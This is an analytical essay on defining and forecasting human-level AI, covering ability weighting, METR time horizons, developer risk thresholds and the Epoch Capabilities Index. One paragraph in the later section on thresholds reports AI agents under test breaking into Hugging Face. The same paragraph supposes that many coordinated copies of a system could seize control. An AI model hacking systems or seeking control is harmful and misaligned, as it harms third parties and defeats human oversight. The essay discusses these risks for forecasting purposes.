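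GPT-5's score of zero for memory storage is the paper's most important result. The model starts each conversation without having learned anything from the last one, unless someone supplies a record of it. Developers compensate by giving models very long texts, such as all of a company's code. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they can mislead people about when AGI will arrive. They expect this workaround to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. It may be good enough for shorter tasks.

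It is unclear how real adults would score. Hendrycks and colleagues define 100% as mastery of everything on their list, and many graduates cannot do calculus or tell which of two notes is higher. Burnell and colleagues criticise existing attempts to measure progress towards AGI for lacking robust comparisons with people. Hendrycks and colleagues also describe tasks rather than set a fixed exam, and they expect different graders to reach different totals, so a lead of two or three points over another model may mean very little.

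The published figures stop at GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The paper calls a score of 100% within a year unlikely. Later models would presumably score higher than GPT-5's 57%, but the old scores are enough to compare the ways of combining them.

### How the weights change the verdict

The paper concedes that other weights could be reasonable. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that a standard list of broad human abilities has 16 entries, and that Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones, such as touch and the control of movement, because they wanted to measure the mind rather than the body. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) treats sensing and movement as central to thought and gives them half the total weight. On that scale, a system with no senses or limbs could not score above 50%, even if it were better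 than Einstein at physics.

Changing how the scores combine matters as much as changing the weights. An ordinary average allows a strength to make up for a weakness. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a machine with 90% for speed and nothing for memory storage still collects 9 points from the two. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, uses a family of averages that can make up for weaknesses to a greater or lesser degree:

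*M*(*p*) = ((*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

Here each *s* is the score for one ability, and *n* is the number of abilities. With *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores count for more. At *p* = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of the scores. At *p* = −1 it is the harmonic mean, and for very large negative values it approaches the lowest score. A system with scores of 90 and 10 gets 50 from the ordinary average, 30 from the geometric mean and 18 from the harmonic mean.

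The table applies several rules to GPT-5's ten scores. Only the first comes from the paper.

| Rule | GPT-5's score |
|---|---|
| Ten abilities with equal weight | 57% |
| Three-quarters of the weight on knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics | 82.5% |
| Six physical and sensory abilities added, with a score of zero for each | 36% |
| Geometric mean, with a millionth of full marks in place of zero | 15% |
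| Lowest ability only | 0% |

The second rule resembles what schools test and gives GPT-5 a good score. If a system instead had to score at least 50% on every ability, GPT-5 would fail on five of the ten.

A single zero score makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a floor of one millionth of full marks. His published figure for GPT-5 is 16%, based on a slightly earlier set of scores that added up to 58%. That figure depends mostly on the floor he chose. With a floor of 1% of full marks, GPT-5 would score about 39%, yet no memory test could measure the difference between the two floors. The measure Fourati recommends averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1. It gives GPT-5 24%, though this figure also depends on the choice of floor.

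He argues that 24% is more realistic because it is closer to the roughly 18% that GPT-5's best version scored on ARC-AGI-2. But percentages on unrelated tests need not agree, and scores on ARC-AGI-2 passed 80% within months. His better argument is that abilities depend on one another, so a very weak one can hold back the rest. If GPT-5's score for memory storage rose from 0% to 30%, its ordinary average would rise by only three points, but its geometric mean would rise from about 15% to 54%. Which average is more accurate depends on the work, since remembering last week matters much more for managing a building site than for translating individual documents.

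Hendrycks and colleagues agree that a single score can hide a critical failure, and they recommend publishing the ten separate scores alongside it. That is sensible, but a forecaster cannot use the ten scores to predict when AI will reach human level unless somebody decides how high each one has to be.

### The case that human level has arrived

In February 2026 *Nature* published a comment by the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and his colleagues Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, all at the University of California San Diego. In the title, they ask whether AI already has human-level intelligence and answer that "the evidence is clear". Erika Johnson wrote in an account for their university that they looked for a standard that people actually meet.

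Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by breadth and depth. A generally intelligent system performs well in many fields, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning. They do not require it to be perfect or universal, because no person knows everything or can do every mental task. They also do not require it to work like a brain or outperform humanity. It does not need a working body either, since the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech and nobody doubted his intelligence.

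They assess the evidence in three tiers. The lowest requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second requires expert performance, such as gold-medal results at olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The third requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which hardly any people make. They conclude that the leading models meet the first two, and that if individual people have general intelligence, these models do too.

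For the lowest tier, a March 2025 study used a test like the one Turing proposed. Judges chatted with a person and with GPT-4.5, and they picked the model as the human 73% of the time. Turing had forecast that judges would be right at most 70% of the time. These judges were right 27% of the time, so his forecast came true about 25 years late. The researchers had told the model to play a particular kind of young person, and it did much worse without that instruction.

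The argument's main strength is that it holds models and people to the same standard. People have false memories and argue badly. Critics often say that a model cannot be intelligent because it makes things up, but they have to explain why such a fault disqualifies a machine and not a person.

An ability can matter a great deal even if general intelligence doesn't require it. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of events. His IQ was still above average, and it would be odd to deny that he had general intelligence. His case supports Chen and colleagues' view that general intelligence doesn't require long-term memory. Yet Molaison needed care for the rest of his life. A model may likewise count as generally intelligent and be unable to do most jobs, so a forecaster who accepted their conclusion would learn little from it about employment or economic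 growth.

*Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes the *Nature* article for moving from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if they were the same. Many people use the second term for a machine that could do most human work. By that standard, the article would need evidence about work, but most of its evidence comes from conversations and exams.

### What a score means in a machine

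In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, an extended version of their reply in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that such evidence cannot establish general intelligence. They cite medical tests on which models still answered correctly after researchers removed information that the questions depended on, so a correct answer did not show that a model had used that information. The same models also became unreliable after small changes to the questions, which made their original scores a poor guide to how they would do in a hospital.

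They also describe an experiment in which people and language models rated news sources under the same conditions. The final ratings were often the same, but when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models gave confident answers. A test made up only of clear cases would miss this difference.

A test score reflects both a system's ability and what it has seen before. In *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, which they later revised to answer the *Nature* article, Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025) point out that nobody calls an adult unintelligent for knowing nothing about an unfamiliar subject. A machine might fail a test because it lacks the ability or because its training left the subject out, and it might pass because it had seen the questions. Adding more tests does not help if they all share this fault. Subasioglu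 and Subasioglu also cite scores in the low single digits on ARC-AGI-2, but models soon scored much higher. Memorised questions are also less of a concern for the models' results at the Mathematical Olympiad, where the problems are new.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that language models lack persistent goals, reason poorly over long periods and rely on people to set tasks and correct mistakes. Reliability alone can make a large difference to long tasks. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time and never notices its mistakes will finish a hundred-step task without error only 37% of the time. People make mistakes at least that often in many jobs, but they usually catch some of them before the end. They also learn which mistakes they tend to make. A model with no memory storage needs outside help to do this.

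Some of their other evidence is weaker. They cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, and a finding that few companies earn meaningful returns from it. But a company may get little from AI because it is slow to reorganise its work, just as hiring a brilliant person for the wrong job would not raise profits. They also play down results in mathematics as quick recombinations of known techniques. That was fair for some early results, but it is harder to defend now that a model has scored almost perfectly on research-level problems.

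In another reply in *Nature*, *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) argues that we do not fully understand how human minds produce behaviour, whereas we know that language models predict text by statistical methods. Since those methods explain what the models do, he sees no need to credit them with intelligence. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, objects that the *Nature* article assumes functionalism, the theory that having a mind depends on what a system does rather than what it is made of.

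Vannacci's argument seems to prove too much, because it would also imply that people would stop being intelligent if neuroscientists explained all human behaviour by the firing of neurons. Knowing that a model predicts text also does not explain how it predicts the next line of a correct proof that nobody has written before. Functionalism is a real point of dispute, but it has little effect on forecasts, because someone who denies that a model thinks can still predict that it will write most of a company's software.

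### The argument against a single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that whether language models have reached human level is a bad question, because human level is a shifting, vague and "arguably unprincipled standard". Both sides of the dispute tend to assume that AI is moving up the single scale of the linear model.

They call it shifting because of the AI effect, and vague because no set of weights is clearly the right one. Different rules give GPT-5 scores from 0% to 82.5%, which supports calling it vague, although some of those rules are more reasonable than others.

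A more basic objection is that the human standard is unprincipled. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, but nobody measures machines against apes. People learn languages easily but are bad at abstract logic, have a tiny working memory and do arithmetic slowly. A test that reflects human strengths will make other kinds of mind look worse than a test designed around, say, a dolphin's strengths would. Chilson and Schwitzgebel instead define intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve goals, and consider it more general when it covers more goals and environments. There are too many possible goals to list, and there is no neutral way to weight them.

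They therefore distinguish "familiar intelligence", which resembles ours, from "strange intelligence", which combines abilities in ways people do not expect. If AI is strange, we can infer little about its general ability from an odd failure. An image program may mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle, but people fall for optical illusions, and we don't conclude that they lack general intelligence. We can infer equally little from a high IQ score, because a machine that earns one may, like a chess program, lack the other abilities that people with such scores usually have.

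An odd failure is weak evidence about a system's general ability, but it may still be a good reason not to put the system in charge of something important. KataGo is a good Go player even though it cannot notice a threatened ring of stones, but an opponent who knows about this weakness can beat it repeatedly.

The complaint that comparing machines with people favours humans also matters less to forecasters than to philosophers. The comparison is a poor way to measure intelligence in the abstract, but a forecaster who wants to know when machines could take over the work of accountants has to compare them with accountants.

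Some comparisons are still possible without a single scale. If one system is at least as good as another at everything and better at something, it comes out ahead under any set of positive weights. In the table of ten abilities, GPT-5 equals or beats GPT-4 on every line, so it improved whatever the weights. The table caps each ability at 10 points, however, so GPT-5 gets no credit for knowing far more facts than any adult or for writing a page in seconds. Only because of this cap does an educated adult seem to be ahead of GPT-5 on every line where the two differ. Without it, each would be ahead on some abilities, and the result would again depend on the weights.

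### Whether correlated scores rescue the scale

Psychologists have partly solved the same problem of weights in human intelligence tests. People who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in the others, so different reasonable weights rank most people in a similar order. This correlation also lets psychologists estimate a single underlying factor, called *g*, and use it to predict how people will do on tests they haven't taken. If AI systems' abilities were also correlated, a single scale might work for them.

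*A Definition of AGI* cites 2024 studies by Ilić and Gignac and by Ren and colleagues, which found that many abilities of AI systems are closely related to the amount of computation used in training. Larger and newer models usually do better on almost everything.

That can produce a correlation without any common ability. Between the ages of four and fourteen, children's feet and vocabularies both grow, so the two are strongly correlated, but nobody reads with their feet. Suppose that two abilities each have a correlation of 0.9 with training computation and are otherwise unrelated. Their correlation with each other will be:

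0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81

To find out whether models have something like *g*, researchers would need to compare models trained with similar amounts of computation and similar data. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) remarks that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without using the literature on human tests, where researchers have long dealt with such questions.

The pattern has exceptions even among current models. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) found in *On the Measure of a Model* that models with higher scores on ARC-AGI puzzles did not necessarily do better on LMArena, a site where people choose between two models' answers, or on practical tasks such as extracting names from documents. The result on practical tasks is stronger evidence against a common ability than the LMArena result, because people on LMArena may simply like a friendly style.

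Dhar and colleagues would rather measure how a system's success changes with difficulty. Two models can each answer half of a test correctly, one by solving all the easy questions and the other by solving a haphazard mix of easy and hard ones. They count the first as more general because its successes are concentrated among the easy questions, so users can predict where it will fail. This measure is useful, but it requires an agreed order of difficulty. Multiplying two twelve-digit numbers is hard for a person and trivial for a computer, while folding a shirt is the reverse. If human effort sets the order, a machine may look haphazard only because it finds different tasks difficult.

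Even a perfect correlation among models would not show where people belong on the scale. Imagine that four models take a mathematics test and a test of learning on the job:

| | Mathematics | Learning on the job |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 10 |
| Model B | 40 | 20 |
| Model C | 60 | 30 |
| Model D | 80 | 40 |
| Person | 50 | 90 |

Each model's score on one test exactly predicts its score on the other, so both tests rank the models in the same order. The prediction fails for the person, who has 50 in mathematics and 90 for learning. A model with 50 in mathematics would have 25 for learning. Model C has already passed human level in mathematics, while Model D is less than halfway there in learning. If the two tests have equal weight, the person leads Model D by 70 to 60, but if mathematics has three-quarters of the weight, Model D leads by 70 to 60.

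A single scale can therefore be quite good for tracking how fast models improve without having a definite point that counts as human level. Someone could predict Model E's scores of 100 and 50 fairly well by extending the trend, but whether Model E would be at human level would still depend on how much weight is given to learning on the job.

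## 2015 to 2026: forecasts that use other thresholds

Most people who forecast human-level AI do so because they expect it to cause something else, such as much faster research, mass unemployment or a system nobody can control. A machine with only some human abilities might be enough to cause any of these. If so, the change could come years before people agree on how to weigh the abilities or whether AI has reached human level.

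Grace argued in 2015 that a machine which has just matched people at its last skill will be far ahead of them at others. This makes it more likely that machines will have serious consequences before they match people overall. It is also a reason to forecast a *capability threshold* instead, meaning a specific ability that should lead to a particular consequence, whether or not the system matches people overall. For example, software that breaks into well-defended computers could do enormous damage even if it couldn't fold a shirt, because the attack doesn't require that skill.

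People can easily misjudge what an outcome depends on, because a machine may make up for a missing skill with a different strength. Go programs beat champions even though they did not reliably notice when a ring of stones was threatened. A scientist has time to pursue only a few ideas, so she needs good taste in choosing them. A system with poor taste might do as well by trying every promising idea and discarding the failures. This works only where attempts take few resources and success is easy to recognise, so it might produce a faster sorting algorithm but not a better way to raise children.

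### Whether human level is necessary or sufficient

Faster research does not require human-level AI. Suppose AI does a share *f* of the work *k* times as fast as people did, and people do the rest at their old speed. Research as a whole then speeds up by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*)

If AI does half of the work almost instantly, research goes twice as fast. It goes five times as fast if AI does 80% of the work, and 100 times as fast if AI does 99%. An AI system that is useless at half of a researcher's job could therefore double the pace, but very large gains require it to do nearly everything. This calculation leaves out experiments that take a fixed amount of time however clever the researcher is, and those would reduce the gains.

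Human-level intelligence may not be sufficient for the dramatic effects people expect either. A machine exactly as good, fast and expensive as one researcher adds one researcher to a field that already has thousands. The dramatic effects would come from machines' advantages over people, such as being cheap to run and easy to copy. Even then, progress could stop at a problem that neither people nor the machines can solve.

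In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the long-term effects of AI, proposed a threshold based on automating research, which he called PASTA ("Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement"). A commenter on the essay *taboo human level intelligence* recommended replacing the term "human-level intelligence" with PASTA. The essay's author liked the idea but wondered whether the threshold was still too high. It probably is for someone worried about research speed doubling, since that could happen with half of the work automated.

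AI could be seriously dangerous before it reaches human level. A system would need a goal its developers did not intend and a means of pursuing it, part of which could be ordinary software that gives it a lasting memory and access to other computers. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Nearly 700 agents took part, according to a report covered in AFP's *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report* (August 2026). A single human-level system probably could not seize control, since billions of people have human-level intelligence and none of them has taken over the world, but a million copies working together might be able to.

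Economic disruption could also start before AI reaches HLMI, the survey definition that covers every task. A machine that did most office work but no plumbing would not meet that definition, but it would put millions of people out of work. Human-level AI that cost far more than a worker would have little direct effect on employment, and even a cheap system might take time to change the economy. Sarma and colleagues cite research showing that productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after the first American factories adopted it, but they add that software can spread much faster.

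The connection to human-level ability is weakest for the question of when machines would deserve moral consideration. Most people think it is wrong to torture a dog, so human-level ability is not necessary. It may not be sufficient either, because nobody knows whether ability brings the capacity to suffer, and a model trained to imitate human writing would describe suffering convincingly whether or not it felt any.

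### Human working time as a unit

METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. A system's *time horizon* is the length of task that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A system with a two-hour horizon is usually several times faster than a person at a two-hour task.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average, to complete tasks as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. The curve can be written as:

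*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *p* is the agent's chance of completing a task that takes people time *t*, *h* is its 50% horizon, and *b* controls how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is two hours and *b* is 1, an agent completes 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

An agent with an even chance of success at a given task length can still be much more reliable at some tasks of that length than at others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

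Human time is only a unit here, like horsepower for engines, and no point on the scale is defined as "human level". Forecasters can measure how fast the horizon grows and choose a task length that matters for their purpose.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's time horizon measure and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), METR estimated the horizon at about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, tested in March.

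METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. Once a system succeeds at nearly all of them, there are too few failures to show where its limit is.

A forecaster might still want to know when AI will have an even chance of completing a software project that takes a person a full working month, or about 167 hours. Starting from 16 hours, the number of doublings needed is:

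log₂(167 / 16) ≈ 3.4

This takes about 14 months if the horizon doubles every four months, and about 24 months if it doubles every seven. Counted from spring 2026, the date would be around mid-2027 or spring 2028.

### How far to trust the projection

The starting value of 16 hours could be badly wrong without changing these dates much. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons themselves were much less certain. If METR's human times were systematically wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. The starting value could then be anywhere from 7 to 37 hours, which would move the projected date by up to about five months at the faster growth rate and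 eight at the slower.

METR's method also excludes people who failed. If three of five professionals give up on a task and the other two finish in six hours, the task counts as six hours long. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because the hard tasks were harder than their official lengths implied.

A more serious problem is that doublings of the time horizon may not all represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the time a task takes people. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both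 are tenfold increases. The projection to 167 hours assumes that the next tenfold increase will be about as hard as earlier ones, and METR's older tasks were too short to test this.

The measured growth rate also depends on the set of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) moved to a larger set and re-estimated 14 models, and most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error. Costa compared seven systems that had figures on both sets and found that each doubling on the old set corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. This change alone would shorten a seven-month doubling time to under six months. With only seven systems, the 1.2 figure is uncertain and could be as low as 1.02 or as high as 1.39.

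Such errors matter more because few other groups collect comparable data. Of 71 measurements of AI progress that Costa gathered, 52 came from METR's time-horizon work. Those 52 share the same tasks and the same people, so they do not independently confirm one another.

METR's main figures cover only software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a rougher version of the method to other work, including driving and operating a computer. It found that horizons grew at similar rates across domains but differed greatly in length. METR expects the horizons for all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a month-long horizon in programming does not imply a month-long horizon in accountancy.

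### Horizons on real work

METR's tasks come with complete instructions, and a program can mark the results. Real work is usually less tidy. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents new tests of how well public models do the work of AI researchers. Newsroom America reports that these include far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

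In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that records from inside AI companies show much shorter horizons than METR's chart, and that the gap is growing. The best published figures are in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which sorts real research tasks by how long they would take a person.

| Human working time | Completed by agents alone, March 2026 | October 2026 |
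|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If each band is represented by its geometric midpoint, 2.8 or 5.7 hours, the formula for *p* gives a rough 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. Both are small fractions of the 16-hour horizon on METR's tasks, which supports Naam's argument. But the horizon doubled about every five months, close to the rate METR found.

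Naam's claim about slow growth concerns the horizon at an 80% success rate. The same calculation puts that horizon at about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, so it barely grew. These two figures are not very reliable, because they extend the curve far below the shortest tasks in the table. But they show how both sides could be right, since agents became much more likely to complete long tasks but not much more reliable at short ones. A company that checks every result might care most about the 50% horizon, while one that wants to leave agents unsupervised needs a success rate well above 80%.

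Success also depended heavily on the kind of work, which a single horizon for "research" doesn't show. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

### Thresholds set by developers

AI companies have a practical reason to define thresholds, because they have promised to add safeguards as their models become more dangerous. Sarma and colleagues note that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all tie these safeguards to specific dangerous abilities rather than to general intelligence.

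OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for cyberattacks, High and Critical. In the April 2025 version, a model with suitable tools is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal. The definition covers no other abilities, so a model could reach this level and still be poor at law or unable to remember the previous day's conversation.

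OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity, as a precaution, in February 2026, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*. On 1 September, it named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level (*Path to Astra*, September 2026). People were still arguing about whether any model had reached human level overall. Astra had scored 99.9% on ARC Prize's games with one harness, but ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. Anyone who had waited for forecasters to agree that AGI had arrived before worrying about AI cyberattacks would have been too late.

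The episode shows that a dangerous ability can arrive before general parity, but it does not show that such arrivals are easy to predict. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (August 2026) that OpenAI said on 7 August it could not rule out the Critical level, less than four weeks before it confirmed that the model had reached that level. OpenAI also wrote the definition and judged whether its own model met it. Phrases in the definition such as "many well-defended systems" are open to interpretation.

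Anthropic's policy of July 2026 includes a threshold for research speed with two conditions, which Cotra (2026) describes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. First, Anthropic must observe or expect that AI capabilities are improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Second, the acceleration must plausibly come from AI doing the research, rather than from more computing power or other inputs. In a filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

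METR spent eleven weeks studying the question inside Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's main result, that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR gave a wider range for the true acceleration, 1.3 to 3, and estimated, with great uncertainty, that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

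Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. The company had not claimed to have done so when the study came out in early November. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report on where the company stood.

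Part of the disagreement could come from the policy's wording. If research doubled in speed and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made it about 1.8 times as fast. That would miss the threshold if AI has to double the speed by itself, but meet it if AI only has to be the main cause. Whether the threshold is met also depends on the baseline period. METR warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent acceleration look larger.

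Anthropic's employees gave a much higher figure in informal polls, estimating on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because making employees faster does not speed up the whole company to the same degree. The two figures are compatible, since by the formula for research speed, making 55% of the work 12 times as fast would double the overall pace.

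In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, though it agreed that they posed little risk of catastrophe. Outsiders can do little to check either judgement. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers go faster. A forecast of a specific threshold is less open to dispute than a forecast of "human level", but people can check it only if someone publishes the measurements.

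### An index without people

The Epoch Capabilities Index, produced by Epoch AI, measures models only against one another. It combines results from dozens of benchmarks by giving each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*, and choosing the values that best fit the scores:

expected score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

The number *a* describes how sharply a benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. If *a* is 0.1, a model 20 points above a benchmark's difficulty should score about 88%, and a model 20 points below it about 12%.

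This is the same kind of curve as the Elo formula, with a benchmark in place of the opponent. Elo ratings can compare two chess players who have never met if a chain of other games connects them. Likewise, the index can compare GPT-4 with a 2026 model because models from the years between took some of the same tests as each, even though GPT-4 would have scored near zero on a test hard enough for the newer model. Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

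The best score on this scale rose from about 126 in March 2023 (GPT-4) to 167 in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra), according to Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026). Forecasters can follow that trend without choosing a group of people to represent humanity, even after individual benchmarks become too easy. If the best score keeps rising at Epoch AI's recent estimate of about 14 points a year, it will be about 181 in September 2027.

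It is hard to know what a model with a score of 181 could do. The index doesn't show the score at which accountants would lose their jobs or power stations would become vulnerable, so a forecaster has to find such thresholds by studying what models with known scores can do. Epoch AI could place people on the scale by having them take the benchmarks, but their position would depend on who took the tests, and abilities that the benchmarks neglect, such as learning a job over several months, would barely affect their scores.

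Equal gains on the index may also represent unequal amounts of progress. In *General capability*, Gregory Lewis (2026) argues that no existing measure of AI capability has a unit that always represents the same increase, as a degree Celsius does for temperature. He accepts that benchmark scores can usually rank models correctly, but argues that they cannot show how much better one model is than another. If he is right, whether AI is improving "twice as fast" depends partly on the scale used to measure it.

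Anthropic's threshold is open to this objection because METR based its figure of 1.9 on the company's own version of the index. The choice of benchmarks is another problem. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies can easily train models by rewarding correct ones. It warns that progress on other work may not have sped up similarly.

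### The case for keeping the human comparison

Some decisions require comparing AI with people. An employer considering an AI system wants to know whether it will do the work as well as the people she would otherwise hire, and for less than their wages. She can't learn that from a score of 167 or from the system's ability to break into computers. The comparison she needs is narrower than one with people in general.

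The phrase "human-level intelligence" is also useful because the public understands it. One commenter under *taboo human level intelligence* defended it as a name for a hypothetical system that is neither obviously below nor obviously above people across a broad range of abilities. Another took it to mean the intelligence of the median or average person, and the author replied that passing this level would be no more significant than passing an IQ of 107 or 126. This seems a sound objection to using the phrase as a danger threshold, but people discussing AI with a minister or a neighbour still need a short name for roughly what they mean.

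Specialists also still use human standards. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi reviews forecasts from late 2026 that give dates for named thresholds. One threshold is AI that can fully automate AI research. He thinks the chance of this arriving in 2027 is somewhat below 50%. Another is "TED-AI", which Sarma and colleagues define as AI that matches or exceeds the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is a stricter version of human level, limited to mental work.

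The other measures also depend on people, though less visibly. OpenAI's Critical level concerns attacks carried out without human help on systems that people have tried to secure. Anthropic compares the speed of research with its speed before AI contributed much, when people did nearly all the work. Kulveit and colleagues observe that tests of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon in effect test a person and an AI system together, so the results depend on what the person could do alone. Even the Epoch index relies on questions that people wrote and thought worth asking.

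Of these thresholds, METR's time horizon depends most directly on people, and the cost of measuring it grows with the horizon. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates the work needed to add 50 new 32-hour tasks and have two specialists complete each one. The specialists would need at least 3,200 hours, and their pay could easily exceed a million dollars. If the tasks were 167 hours long, the work would take 16,700 hours, or about eight years for one person working full-time. For tasks that long, researchers will probably have to estimate the human time instead of measuring it.
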